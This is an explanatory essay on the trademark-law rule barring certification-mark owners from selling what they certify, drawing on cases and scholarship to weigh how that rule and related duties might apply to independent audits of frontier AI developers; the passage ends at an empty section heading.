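# Keeping the certifier separate from the certified: the certification mark rule and paid audits of frontier AI

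## Certification marks, auditors and three kinds of conflict

A certification mark is a registered sign showing that another party's goods or services meet the mark owner's standard. Such marks appear on Idaho potatoes, New York State milk and household appliances. A paralegal in Florida who meets the competency standards of the state bar and supreme court can also print one on a business card. To register a certification mark in the United States, an organisation must declare that it does not make or sell what it certifies. It has less reason to bend the standard when it has no goods or services of its own to favour.

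Many people want the most capable AI systems to be assessed similarly, by someone who did not build them and whose judgement others can rely on. But the companies that build these systems have a large say in who assesses them and on what terms, and sometimes pay for the work. An auditor that builds no AI can still depend on these companies for its income.

### Two signs on one dishwasher

*Certification mark applications*, a guide from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), uses as its standard example a dishwasher that carries both the LG logo and the blue ENERGY STAR label. The logo is an ordinary trademark, which LG owns and displays to show buyers which company the machine comes from. The ENERGY STAR label belongs to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which neither makes nor sells the dishwasher. LG puts the label on the machine to show buyers that it passed a test against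 EPA's energy-efficiency standards.

Here, EPA is the certifier, the body that owns the mark, decides who may use it and is responsible for what it means. LG is an authorised user, a business that may display the mark because its goods or services meet the standard. The standard is the set of written conditions an authorised user must meet.

Under the agreement that DOE and EPA (2026) signed in March, the Department of Energy takes over the lead of the programme. According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* page, the two agencies plan to finish the transition, including the transfer of the mark's ownership, by July 2027. The example will still hold, because the Department of Energy, like EPA, does not sell the products that carry the mark.

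A certifier need not do the inspecting. USPTO's guide notes that an inspector whom the certifier hires does not thereby own the mark, and in the ENERGY STAR programme outside organisations do nearly all the checking of products. A manufacturer signs an agreement with EPA and has its product tested in a laboratory that EPA recognises. A private organisation called a certification body then reviews the test report and decides whether the model qualifies. In EPA's *ENERGY STAR Certification*, the agency counts more than twenty certification bodies and more than 500 laboratories under its oversight. So EPA has handed over most of the deciding, but it still answers for what the label means. (The similar names are a nuisance. "Certifier" always means the owner of the mark, and a "certification body" is one of these private reviewers.)

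Auditors also need to be checked. Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body above the auditor, that the auditor is competent and impartial. EPA's *Accreditation Body Resources* describes organisations that accredit certification bodies and laboratories, continue to audit them and report the results to EPA. These organisations assess certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for organisations that certify products.

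This machinery is newer than the label, which dates from 1992. For most kinds of product, the programme used to accept manufacturers' own efficiency figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested that system between June 2009 and March 2010. Its staff invented four manufacturing companies and submitted twenty fictitious products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that fifteen got the label, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a computer monitor that was approved within thirty minutes. The programme rejected two products, and GAO withdrew the other three after receiving no decision. Two of the invented firms received enquiries from real companies that wanted to buy their products.

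The agencies behind the label had no appliances of their own to favour, yet they certified products that did not exist, so freedom from commercial rivalry does not guarantee sound certification. The problem was too little checking, as the programme asked for independent verification of only four of the twenty products. The control worked in two of those four cases, which GAO attributed to the programme's requirement that a specific firm of its choosing do the verification. GAO looked only at how products got the label, not at the testing of products already on sale, so its result does not assess the whole programme.

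In 2011, EPA began requiring products to be tested in a recognised laboratory and reviewed by a recognised certification body before they could carry the label (ILAC and IAF, 2021). ILAC and IAF are the international associations of accreditation bodies, so they obviously favour reforms that require accreditation, but the change they report is a matter of record.

### Why outsiders want audits of AI companies

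A consumer magazine can buy a dishwasher and measure how much electricity it uses, but it cannot test most of what matters about a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Outsiders can use such a company's public products but cannot see how it trained them, how well it protects them from theft, what it runs only internally, or how its managers resolve conflicts between the safety team's concerns and the launch schedule.

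Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full description of a model's safeguards would help people who want to break them, and companies have trade secrets and customer data to protect. Brundage and colleagues therefore think publishing more will not be enough. They want outside experts to examine the confidential material and report conclusions that everyone else can use. They point to financial auditors and penetration testers (specialists who attack a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weak points), who already work with sensitive information in this way.

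Existing assessments have considerable weaknesses. At the end of 2025, according to a survey by the same authors, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. When a developer granted more, it usually did so under a one-off private contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers of the published result may be unable to tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. The developer's own tests are hardly better, because the company that wants to release a model quickly also decides whether the model is too dangerous to release.

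Governments could do the checking instead, and they already do some of it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the checking, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. That preference warrants some caution, because several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would supply the audits, including METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models. But the paper's description of the secrecy and the private contracts does not depend on this preference, and it is enough to explain why people want outside audits.

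### Tests, audits and certificates

People often talk about "testing", "auditing" and "certifying" AI as if these were one activity.

Testing a model means measuring what it does, for example whether it can help someone break into a computer network or how often it deceives its user. The result is a finding about one model under certain conditions.

An audit is a check of a developer's claims, systems and practices by an outside organisation, the auditor, using non-public information. The auditor may or may not also issue a certificate. An audit normally includes tests, but the auditor also reads internal records, interviews staff and checks whether the company follows its safety policy. Brundage and colleagues insist on this wider view because a flawless test of one component can miss a company's main risks. For instance, testers may never see a dangerous model that the company uses only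 internally.

The same paper also sets out four assurance levels, which differ in how much an audit can establish. The lowest corresponds to the best of current practice, and the paper places METR's review of a risk report by the developer Anthropic at this level. Here the auditor still takes much of the company's information on trust. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

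A certificate is a decision that a product, service or company meets a standard, and it allows the holder to say so in public. An auditor can publish a long and critical report without granting or refusing anything. ENERGY STAR, by contrast, issues a great many certificates based on product tests, with little inquiry into the manufacturer as an organisation.

A certificate for frontier AI would be harder to get right than one for dishwashers, for two reasons. First, it needs a standard, and in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard existed even for what a rigorous audit involves. Second, developers alter AI systems all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A dishwasher model stays much the same until the manufacturer redesigns it,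 and the manufacturer must then tell the certification body about any change that could disqualify it from the label.

### Competition, dependence and affiliation

A certifier or auditor has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain from reaching a particular conclusion. This gain can arise in three ways, and a rule that addresses one may not address the others.

A conflict of competition arises when a certifier sells the same kind of goods it certifies. If LG owned the ENERGY STAR mark, its rivals would need LG's permission to put the label on their dishwashers, and LG could refuse them, delay them, or write the standard to favor its own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic have already come close to this arrangement by assessing the safety of each other's systems. Each company knows better than almost anyone where to look for faults in such a system, and each would profit if customers lost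 faith in the other. Trademark law addresses this conflict with the owner-use ban, which bars a certifier from producing or marketing the goods or services its mark certifies.

Dependence means that the judge needs something from the party it judges, usually money. Under EPA's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Certification Bodies* (2015), manufacturers are the certification bodies' clients and also fund the later tests that verify whether certified products still perform. EPA accepted this dependence but set limits on it. The certification body must obtain the test unit itself, from a shop if possible, and may not let the manufacturer pick the sample. If the unit fails, the body may not tell the manufacturer before it tells EPA.

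In AI, access may matter as much as money. Auditors need developers to let them in, so even an auditor funded by charitable grants has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Working inside a company creates a milder version of the same problem, even if no money changes hands. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, with about the same access as the company's own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, told Krywko that such auditors would get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

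Affiliation covers ties of ownership and advice. The developer might own part of the auditor or have staff on the auditor's advisory board, or the auditor might have helped write the safety plan it later judges. ENERGY STAR has a mild form of this conflict too. EPA's 2015 conditions allow a certification body to accept test results from a laboratory the manufacturer owns if the body witnesses or supervises the testing, monitors the laboratory's impartiality and takes full responsibility for the results.

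An auditor that competes with the companies it audits is tempted to be too hard on them, and they will notice and complain. A dependent or affiliated auditor is tempted to be too lenient, which gives the audited company no reason to complain. Customers and bystanders who rely on the result might object, but they cannot see the confidential evidence that would show them something was wrong.

The ban on owners using their own certification marks could stop a developer from owning the mark that certifies its models. It is unclear whether a rule aimed at competition can also help with dependence, where an auditor builds no AI but needs the developer's money or permission for access.

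## The ban on using one's own certification mark

The owner-use ban comes from three sections of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute of 1946, and one regulation. Together they make the registration of a certification mark depend on its owner not trading in the goods that carry it, though none of them forbids a certifier to go into business.

### The text

Under 15 U.S.C. 1127, a certification mark is a word, name, symbol or device that someone other than its owner uses, or that the owner genuinely intends to let someone else use, to certify something about that other person's goods or services. The mark can certify where the goods come from, what they are made of, how they were made, their quality or accuracy, or that union members did the work. A company that puts a mark only on its own goods therefore does not have a certification mark, however strict its standard.

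The next provision, 15 U.S.C. 1054, allows whoever legitimately controls such a mark to register it, under much the same rules as a trademark. It excludes marks whose use falsely suggests that the owner or a user makes or sells the goods.

The ban is in 15 U.S.C. 1064(5), which lists four grounds for cancelling a certification mark's registration. Ground (B) applies when the owner "engages in the production or marketing" of any goods or services that carry the mark. Ground (C) applies when the owner lets people use the mark for purposes other than certifying, such as decoration on merchandise. The other two grounds concern control of the mark and unequal treatment of applicants. A challenger can raise any of the four grounds "at any time", so an owner that starts selling certified goods twenty years after registration is as open to cancellation as one that sold them from the start.

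The regulation, 37 CFR 2.45, requires the applicant to state that it does not, or will not, produce or market the goods or services that carry the mark. According to TMEP's *Service Marks, Collective Marks, and Certification Marks*, a chapter of USPTO's manual for examiners, the applicant need not swear to this statement, and examiners accept it unless facts in the file contradict it. USPTO's public guide is stricter, at least on paper, and requires an organisation that is already certifying to verify the statement in a signed declaration.

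Examiners do make one check of their own, searching the register for trademarks that the applicant owns or has applied for, according to the United States' *Certification and Collective Marks Formalities* (2009), a submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization. If the examiner finds that the applicant makes or markets the certified goods, the USPTO refuses registration. The search would catch an applicant that had registered the same sign as a brand, but would probably miss one that sells the goods under an unrelated name.

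Congress has revised the definition of a certification mark since 1946. Simms (1987) quoted the older wording, which covered only marks that other people were already using, in *In re The University of Mississippi*, an opinion for the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which hears appeals from USPTO's examiners. The Trademark Law Revision Act of 1988 let applicants file based on an intention to use a mark, and the definition now also covers marks the owner intends to let others use. This is also why the applicant's statement has two tenses, "is not engaged" for a programme that is already running and "will not engage" for one that has yet to start. The ban itself stayed the same, and the ground for cancellation that Simms quoted has the same words as today's.

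### Promoting the programme

Section 1064 lets the owner of a certification mark use it in advertising to promote recognition of the certification programme or of the goods and services that meet the standard. Without this exception, a ban on "marketing" certified goods, taken literally, would stop a certifier from telling shoppers to look for them. The exception applies only if the owner does not itself produce, manufacture or sell certified goods that carry the identical mark. For example, the Idaho Potato Commission, which owns the mark GROWN IN IDAHO, can pay for advertisements that praise Idaho potatoes as long as it neither grows nor sells any.

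The exception seems to have reached the application forms late. In 2009, the United States suggested wording for the applicant's statement that flatly denied any production or marketing and did not mention promotion, whereas the current wording includes the exception in full. Fromer (2017), in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)*, a law review article on how certifiers misuse their marks, still reports a narrower understanding, under which an owner may advertise its programme but may not promote the certified goods. The statute permits both, which is a real concession because a certifier that spends its budget promoting its users' goods has tied its success to theirs, even though it sells nothing.

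### Why one sign cannot do both jobs

An owner that registers a sign as a certification mark cannot also register it as a trademark for the same goods or services. If the sign were used as both on the same product, a buyer could not tell whether it identified the maker or showed that an outsider had checked the product. Under the TMEP, such a sign is invalid for either purpose.

The bar covers signs that are identical or so similar that buyers would take them for the same one. Changing the lettering does not avoid the bar, but a meaningful addition can. 88Open Consortium owned six registrations of the name 88OPEN as trademarks, service marks and membership marks, and the Board still let it register 88OPEN COMPATIBILITY CERTIFIED, with a design, as a certification mark. The added words made it clear to people that this version of the sign certified something.

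An owner can also register the same sign as a trademark for goods other than those it certifies. If it decides to start selling the goods it used to certify, it can surrender the certification mark registration and apply for a trademark instead.

In 1982 the University of Mississippi applied to register its seal as a certification mark, arguing that the gold seal on a diploma certifies that the graduate has met the faculty's requirements. It made the statements the regulation required, including that it did not market the services in question. In 1987 the Board upheld the examiner's refusal, relying on what the university did rather than on those statements. As Simms explained, the university was not certifying anyone else's goods or services. It taught the students itself, and the seal made its own diplomas official, so the seal might be a service mark for the university's teaching.

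The university's licensing programme was a second problem. The university had offered manufacturers the use of the seal on their products, subject to its consent. Its lawyer replied that it had not granted any licence for the seal. The Board held that the offer was still a problem, because licensed use of this kind benefits the licensor, which a certification mark may not do. It relied on *In re Florida Citrus Commission* (1968), in which the Board had called the certification mark "a special creature" with a purpose unlike that of a trademark.

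The case shows that the applicant's statement is not conclusive when someone examines the facts. But the facts here were easy to find, because the university had described its use of the seal in its own application and had included details of the licensing programme in another application at the same office.

### The reason for the ban

Confusion about the sign would justify the rule against double registration, but it does not fully explain why a certifier must stay out of the trade. Fromer gives the usual explanation, that a certifier selling competing goods has a conflict of competition and can no longer judge objectively. When it rejects goods that qualify, buyers also lose accurate information about them.

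The ban exists because certifiers would be tempted to favour their own products, so nobody has to prove that a particular certifier was biased. It removes the opportunity for favouritism, which is easier to police than motive. A tribunal can usually establish whether a company sells dishwashers much more easily than why it refused to certify a competitor's dishwasher.

### What the owner may still do

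The ban's wording is narrower than its purpose. Suppose a dishwasher maker owned an efficiency label and granted it to other makers but never put it on its own machines. It would compete with every company it judged, yet on a literal reading of the ban it would not be selling any goods that carry the mark. The proviso about the "identical certification mark" in the promotion exception supports that reading. TMEP does not settle the question, but it allows the owner of a certification mark to sell goods, so long as the owner does not use the mark as its own trademark on the goods the mark certifies.

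The manual's example is a manufacturer of wood preservatives that certifies wood treated and sold by others. It may certify, among other things, that the wood contains its own branded preservative. The manufacturer gains a sale every time a timber company qualifies, even though it does not compete with those companies.

It is less clear how the ban applies to affiliates. Under TMEP's *Substantive Examination of Applications*, a trademark owner can base its claim to a mark on use by a related company, when the benefit of that use goes to the owner. The chapter on certification marks likewise treats related companies' production of goods for the owner as trademark use, not certification. So a certifier could hardly escape the ban by having a subsidiary make the goods on its instructions. But the ground for cancellation names only the registrant, not a parent company, a sister company that runs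 its own business, or a shareholder. Someone drafting a similar rule would do better to name these parties than to rely on a tribunal to interpret the rule as covering them.

The ban does not stop the users of a mark from controlling the certifier. Trade associations are among the manual's standard examples of certifiers, and their members may be the very businesses that want the mark. The Motion Picture Association of America, which owns the film ratings G, PG, PG-13, R and NC-17 as certification marks, makes no films itself, but it is the trade association of the large film studios. Fromer recounts the complaint of an independent producer who could not get an R for a film about a serial killer, and who claimed that far gorier films from outside the independent sector were getting one. If the complaint was fair, the certifier's membership led to the bias that the ban exists to prevent.

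The ban does not forbid fees either. According to press reports that Fromer cites, the film ratings brought in more than $5 million in 2012, and the Orthodox Union, which certifies kosher food, made "millions of dollars in profit" from certification in 2007. A certifier can therefore comply with the ban while getting all its income from the companies it judges.

Enforcement depends on someone petitioning to cancel the registration. Anyone who believes it damages them can do so, and so can the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. The most likely petitioner is a rival that the certifier has refused to certify.

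The penalty under the ban itself is loss of the registration. Fromer points out that an owner need not register a mark to have legal protection, although registration brings advantages such as stronger remedies in federal court. Losing the registration would badly hurt a certifier whose mark is its whole business. A large manufacturer might accept the loss to enter a profitable market, especially since it could then apply to register the sign as a trademark.

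### The ban in other countries

Mogyoros (2022), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Re-Certifying Trademark Law*, finds much the same rule in the EU's trade mark regulation of 2017 (Article 83(2)), the UK's Trade Marks Act 1994 (Schedule 2, paragraph 4) and Canada's Trademarks Act (section 23(1)). The British and EU provisions bar a business from owning a certification mark if it supplies goods or services of the kind certified. They would bar even the dishwasher maker that keeps its label off its own machines, so they fit the reason for the ban better than the American wording does.

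The rule is not universal. Jeffrey Belson, whose treatise on certification marks Mogyoros quotes, calls it fundamental in "most but not all" Anglo-American jurisdictions.

Some countries examine the certifier or its scheme as well as what the owner sells. In Australia, the competition and consumer regulator must review and approve a certification mark before registration. Britain had a similar requirement until the 1994 Act ended the role of its consumer affairs officials. It still requires a certifier to be competent to certify, but its registry is unlikely to question an established trade body's competence. British officials also review certifiers' fees, Fromer notes, so that the cost does not shut out businesses that would otherwise qualify. This protects applicants from overcharging but does not change the certifier's reliance on their money.

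### Seals that companies award themselves

A company can certify its own goods without breaking the ban by registering its seal as an ordinary trademark, since none of the rules on certification marks then apply. Mogyoros calls such signs pseudo-certification marks and divides those that companies award themselves into two kinds. An in-house mark makes it obvious that the company is vouching for itself, and the thesis discusses Nestlé's Cocoa Plan under this heading. A "specious" mark gives buyers the impression that an outsider did the checking.

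A US federal court in Brooklyn has accepted a company's use of an ordinary trademark to certify its own product. The North American Olive Oil Association, a trade association of producers, packagers and importers, runs a testing programme with a registered certification mark. It sued an olive oil producer that used its own trademark to declare its oil "Ultra Premium". The court dismissed the case without allowing the association to amend its complaint. The court did not consider the word "certified" inherently misleading when a company certifies itself, and it rejected the argument that the producer had passed its trademark off as a certification mark. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet, discussing the ruling in May 2020, thought the court had paid little attention to why the law treats the two types of mark differently.

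The FTC treats seals as advertising. Belson cites its guidance that a seal or ecolabel in an advertisement should have text next to it specifying the certified attributes and their limits. Such guidance can reduce the harm from a misleading seal, but a company can comply by adding an honest explanation and still award the seal to itself. The owner-use ban therefore governs one category on the trademark register, and a self-certifying company can choose the other.

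### Should certification marks exist at all?

Mogyoros concludes that legislators should abolish certification marks and have certifiers use ordinary trademarks instead. A certifier would register its sign for certification services and license it to companies that meet its conditions.

Mogyoros argues that a certification mark gives buyers a reason to trust the organisation behind it. The mark does not have to state its standard, and few shoppers could check a claim about farming methods or factory wages even if it did. People judge whether an organisation deserves trust by its record, its present conduct and the way it presents itself, so a certifier with a well-developed brand gives them more to judge by. Ordinary trademark law helps an owner build a brand by leaving the owner in control of who uses the sign, while the rules for certification marks take away some of that control. Since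 ordinary trademarks are already used for much certification, and shoppers cannot tell the two types of mark apart, Mogyoros sees little point in keeping both.

The main example is the Kitemark, a British quality mark that dates from 1902. Its owner, the British Standards Institution (BSI), had registered it as a certification mark by 1921 and applied in 2012 to register it as an ordinary trademark. BSI said certification mark status imposed commercial restrictions and that it wanted to realise the full value of the brand. After a company called Omega Flex objected, the UK Intellectual Property Office allowed the new registration for services connected with certification but refused it for most of the goods the old registration had covered.

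The reasons for that refusal count against abolition. According to BSI's evidence, 93% of British adults believed that products with the Kitemark were safer. With an ordinary trademark for goods, BSI could have licensed the sign for products that met no standard, or refused it to products that did. The official who decided the case saw a widespread threat of deception. People had come to trust the Kitemark over some ninety years as a certification mark, and would have kept trusting it after the restrictions ended.

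EU law presents a separate obstacle, because a sign that serves only as a label of quality is not in genuine use as an ordinary trademark. The EU's Court of Justice held this in 2017, in a case about a cotton-flower sign that a German association had registered as an ordinary trademark and licensed to textile companies for goods made of high-quality cotton. The court reasoned that such a label does not also guarantee that the goods come from a single undertaking responsible for them. Mogyoros replies that the association should have registered the sign for certification services instead of textiles, and proposes that legislators clarify the law.

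Mogyoros acknowledges in the thesis that abolition would remove the requirement that a certifier be a third party. Consumer law would then have to deal with insincere claims, and competition law with certifiers that exclude companies unfairly. Mogyoros considers losing the requirement a small loss because certifiers are seldom truly independent anyway. Mogyoros also concedes that the evidence for why owners prefer ordinary trademarks is anecdotal.

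The weakest step in the argument is its reliance on reputation. Concern for its reputation keeps a certifier careful only if people eventually learn when it was wrong, and buyers cannot observe the qualities that most need certifying, even after the purchase. No one could tell from ENERGY STAR's good reputation that the programme would certify invented products, and the problem emerged only when GAO tested it.

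Mogyoros is more persuasive in arguing that the present rules achieve less than they are supposed to, but that is also a reason to repair them. Jessica Lai, a legal scholar whom the thesis discusses, would require every registered certification mark to carry a sign such as "Cert. TM", so that buyers could tell it from a company's own seal. Fromer would keep certification marks within trademark law and add procedural duties, including random audits of certifiers' decisions. Abolition would instead end the duty to file with the trademark office a written standard that outsiders can hold the certifier to.

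## Holding users to a written standard

Besides not producing or selling what it certifies, a US certifier must put its standard in writing, control how others use the mark, and certify anyone whose goods or services meet the standard. It can lose its registration for failing to control the mark (15 U.S.C. 1064(5)(A)) or for turning away a qualified applicant (1064(5)(D)). None of these duties governs how demanding the standard must be.

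### What the owner files

An applicant describes what its mark certifies in a short certification statement, which appears on the registration certificate. The TMEP requires the statement to be detailed enough to give the public proper notice, so "quality" alone is too vague if the mark certifies the strength of a material or the purity of a strain of seed. The applicant must also file a copy of the standard, but an organisation that applies before its programme is running can wait until somebody is using the mark.

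The certifier can adopt someone else's standard, such as the specifications of a government agency or a private research organisation. The standard must cover everything listed in the application, so a certifier that lists "olive oil" cannot file rules for extra virgin oil only. If the standard runs to a thousand pages or more, the USPTO may accept a permanent link and a synopsis instead.

The applicant also verifies, in an affidavit or signed declaration, that it exercises legitimate control over the mark. If anything in the file casts doubt on this, the examiner must ask for an explanation or supporting documents.

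The owner cannot materially alter the certification statement, during the application or after registration, but it can rewrite the standard behind it. Under a rule that the USPTO published in the Federal Register (2015), an owner that has changed its standard must file the new version with the next declaration it submits to maintain its registration. The rule is meant to keep the public record current, according to the National Law Review's *Changes in U.S Certification Mark Requirements*. But an outdated standard can stay on the record for years, because these declarations are due only between the fifth and sixth years after registration, again before the tenth, and every ten years after that.

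Anyone can read what the owner has filed. Trademark law does not require the owner to publish its standard anywhere else, announce changes to it, or explain why it certifies one applicant and refuses another.

Certification statements vary widely in detail. Rubin (2019) gives two examples in *Missing the (Certification) Mark*, a study of US states as certifiers. MADE IN TENNESSEE certifies that a company manufactured its goods in the state and markets them in line with the certifier's standards, which the statement does not describe. MADE IN ALASKA has separate tests for four kinds of product. If a company does part of the manufacturing elsewhere, it must show that no plant in Alaska could have done that part and that at least 51% of the value-adding processes took place in the state. A manufacturer refused the Alaska mark could check the decision against the certification statement, but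 one refused the Tennessee mark would first have to find the standards.

### How much control is enough

The statute requires control without defining it. In *Midwest Plastic Fabricators v. Underwriters Laboratories* (1990), a manufacturer challenged the marks of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products for safety. The manufacturer produced evidence of a few counterfeit and substandard products that carried the UL mark, but the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled for UL. *Running Like Clockwork* (Heavner, 2013) explains that the court accepted that no certifier can control every use of its mark, and that UL had since acted against most of these products. A certifier must take reasonable steps to control its mark, though some bad products will still get through.

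A certifier that does no checking fails this test. Fromer mentions a MADE IN USA mark whose owner let businesses use it without checking where they made their goods.

Control also means pursuing companies that use the mark without permission. Heavner and Segers describe two of UL's cases in The Trademark Reporter (2025), including one against Space Chariot, a hoverboard seller. In January 2016 the company was advertising all its hoverboards as UL certified, although UL had no safety standard for hoverboards until February and certified none until May. A court refused to order a surprise seizure of the boards, partly because UL had not shown that the seller would hide or destroy them, but it granted a temporary restraining order.

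The other case concerned butane canisters. UL had certified one line, and the importer ICCS brought in a different line bearing the UL mark. ICCS argued that the two lines were the same product. Its contract allowed them to be treated that way, but only after UL had verified that any differences were superficial. US customs seized 29,008 canisters. UL later approved the new line, but in 2020 the Federal Circuit held that the marks were counterfeit because UL had not approved the line when the canisters entered the country.

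### The Swiss watch case

Heavner considers *Swiss Watch International v. Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry* (2012) probably the most thorough examination of the grounds for cancelling a certification mark. The Federation, a trade association, owns the certification marks SWISS and SWISS MADE for watches. Under its standard, a watch qualified if it had a Swiss movement (the mechanism that keeps time) and the maker put the movement in its case and did the final inspection in Switzerland.

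Swiss Watch International, an American manufacturer, petitioned the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board to cancel the Federation's marks. The USPTO had refused to register the company's own trademarks, SWISS WATCH INTERNATIONAL and SWISS LEGEND, because of those marks.

On control, the company showed that various watchmakers were using the word "Swiss" without a licence from the Federation. The Board agreed that there was some misuse, but not enough to justify cancellation. It required only reasonable steps to keep the public from being misled, and the Federation had taken many. The Federation paid for services that watched for misuse worldwide, opposed other companies' trademark applications, monitored the trade press and the internet, obtained sample watches and took action over mislabelled ones.

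On equal treatment, the company argued that the Federation's standard was wrong, not that the Federation had rejected watches that met it. It said that a watch could be Swiss without being cased or inspected in Switzerland, and that US customs would have accepted the label on its watches. The Board replied that the statute let it decide only whether the Federation applied its standard uniformly. The Federation did not have to follow customs practice, and it did not matter, in a passage Fromer quotes, "whether the [TTAB] or a third party likes the standards".

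The company also complained that the Federation had refused to certify the company's watches, but it had no evidence that it had ever formally applied or shown that its watches qualified. The Federation could answer the complaint from its business records, and Heavner thinks the case might have gone differently without them.

The Board also rejected the company's other arguments. The company objected that the Federation let members use trademarks such as SWISS ARMY, but the Board found these too different from the certification marks to count as misuse of them. The Board also did not accept that "Swiss" had become a generic name for a type of watch, or that the Federation had deceived the examiner.

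The ruling protects a certifier from applicants who dislike its standard, whether that standard is strict or weak. A certifier whose standard every applicant can meet complies with the equal treatment rule as long as it certifies them all.

### Refusing someone who qualifies

Rubin's best example of unequal treatment involves the ALASKA GROWN mark, which covers plants grown to a finished product in Alaska. The state's legal cannabis industry grows, harvests and sells its plants there, but the state's agriculture division refused to certify cannabis because it feared losing federal funding. That reason may be sensible, but it is not in the standard, and Rubin concludes that the refusal conflicts with federal law.

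Colorado avoided this problem by writing the exclusion into its standard. Its COLORADO COMPANY mark is open only to goods and services that "do not consist of, or relate to marijuana". If the state later wants to remove the exclusion, it will face the rule against materially altering a certification statement.

An applicant with a good complaint may still have no useful remedy. Section 1064 provides for cancellation of the mark but, as Rubin points out, does not let a rejected business sue the certifier for damages or for an order to certify it. A cannabis grower who wants to use the ALASKA GROWN label would gain little from having it cancelled.

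The equal treatment rule is also one-sided, because it gives rejected applicants grounds to complain but gives none to buyers who think the certifier was too generous. A buyer would instead have to argue that the certifier had lost control of its mark, and show that it had not taken reasonable steps to keep control. The rule would therefore do little about a lenient AI auditor.

### Standards that bend

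Heavner believes the equal treatment rule prevents certifiers from applying secret criteria. Fromer's three cases suggest that the rule often cannot prevent this, because a certifier can file a vague standard or change a clear one.

Jezebel, a kosher restaurant that opened in Manhattan in 2012, applied for the Orthodox Union's mark some months later. The Union did not object to the food but refused to certify the restaurant until the owners changed its name, because the biblical Jezebel was "a clearly wicked person". They renamed it JSoho, and it closed within a year, though it had also changed chefs and had mixed reviews. The mark's registration certifies only that the Union's rabbis supervise the production of the food and the service, which leaves the rabbis to decide what counts as kosher. But in its public guidance, the Union discussed only food and stated that, for packaged products,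 the mark had nothing to do with the label's content.

Film ratings depend openly on opinion. An R certifies that a film is, "in the opinion of" the Motion Picture Association of America, an adult film in some respects. Waguespack and Sorenson, whose study Fromer cites, compared the association's ratings with scores from an independent website for parents. Among films with middling scores, those from the major studios were 24.2% less likely to get an R than those from independent producers. The gap fell to 7.1% after the researchers allowed for the independents' greater tendency to use controversial material. The remaining gap fits the independents' complaints of favouritism, but Fromer accepts that the studios might be better at arguing for the rating they want.

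The watch standard, by contrast, was precise. A movement counted as Swiss if Swiss components made up at least 50% of its value. The threshold later rose to 60% after pressure from watchmakers in Switzerland who feared foreign competition, though smaller Swiss makers that relied on cheaper imported parts worried about losing the label. Both thresholds fit the registration's certification statement, which says only that the watches originate in Switzerland. The rule against altering that statement thus unfortunately gives owners a reason to keep it broad.

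Fromer does not want to fix standards in place, mainly because of what happened with the "organic" label on American food. Congress ordered a national standard in 1990, and the Department of Agriculture took more than a decade to issue detailed rules. Critics soon objected that the rules covered how farmers produced food but not what was in it, such as pesticide residues, and that they had fallen behind what buyers wanted. A certifier with more freedom can respond to buyers faster. Kosher diners, for example, may care about a restaurant's name and atmosphere, in which case the Orthodox Union was giving them what they wanted.

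Fromer would therefore regulate how certifiers set and apply their standards. Certifiers would face random audits and might also have to publish their detailed tests, invite comments before changing them, give reasons for their decisions and hear appeals from applicants they refuse. Antitrust law would deal with certifiers that abuse their market power. Fromer also suggests introducing a new mark when a standard needs refining, as the film association did with NC-17, so that the old mark keeps its meaning.

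These measures would have helped Jezebel's owners, who could have learned in advance that names counted, or could have challenged the refusal. They would have done less for the small watchmakers, because the Federation could have listened to every objection and still raised the threshold.

### What an AI audit could certify against

The simplest standard for an AI certificate would be the developer's own safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one. Trademark law would allow this choice, since a certifier may adopt a standard that someone else wrote.

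An auditor could fail a developer for breaking a definite promise in its framework, such as a deadline for publishing test results. But the developer wrote the promises and can change them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A mark based on such frameworks could truthfully certify only that a company had kept its own promises. It would therefore mean something different for each company, and the company that had promised least could earn it most easily.

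No single developer can rewrite ISO/IEC 42001, because national standards bodies vote on revisions. A joint committee of two international standards organisations published the standard in December 2023, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including whether it has a policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects its mistakes. A developer can fail by not doing these things. However, each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could follow the required process, release a dangerous model and still pass.

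AIUC-1 is closer to a product standard. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It covers areas such as data protection, security and harmful output, and requires tests of the agent as well as a review of the company's policies, so an agent can fail because of what it does. The start-up controls the text and revises it frequently, which suits a fast-moving technology but leaves the start-up as free as the certifiers Fromer criticises. AIUC-1 is also meant for agents that businesses buy and use, so outsiders would not learn much from it about a model that a frontier developer keeps for internal use.

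Some newer standards apply to the assessors instead. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, is for organisations that certify AI management systems, and AEF-1 is for evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice binds the developers that sign it, but they still write their own safety frameworks. A certifier that wanted one pass mark for the safeguards on every company's models could not copy it from any of these documents.

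### Turning a promise into a test

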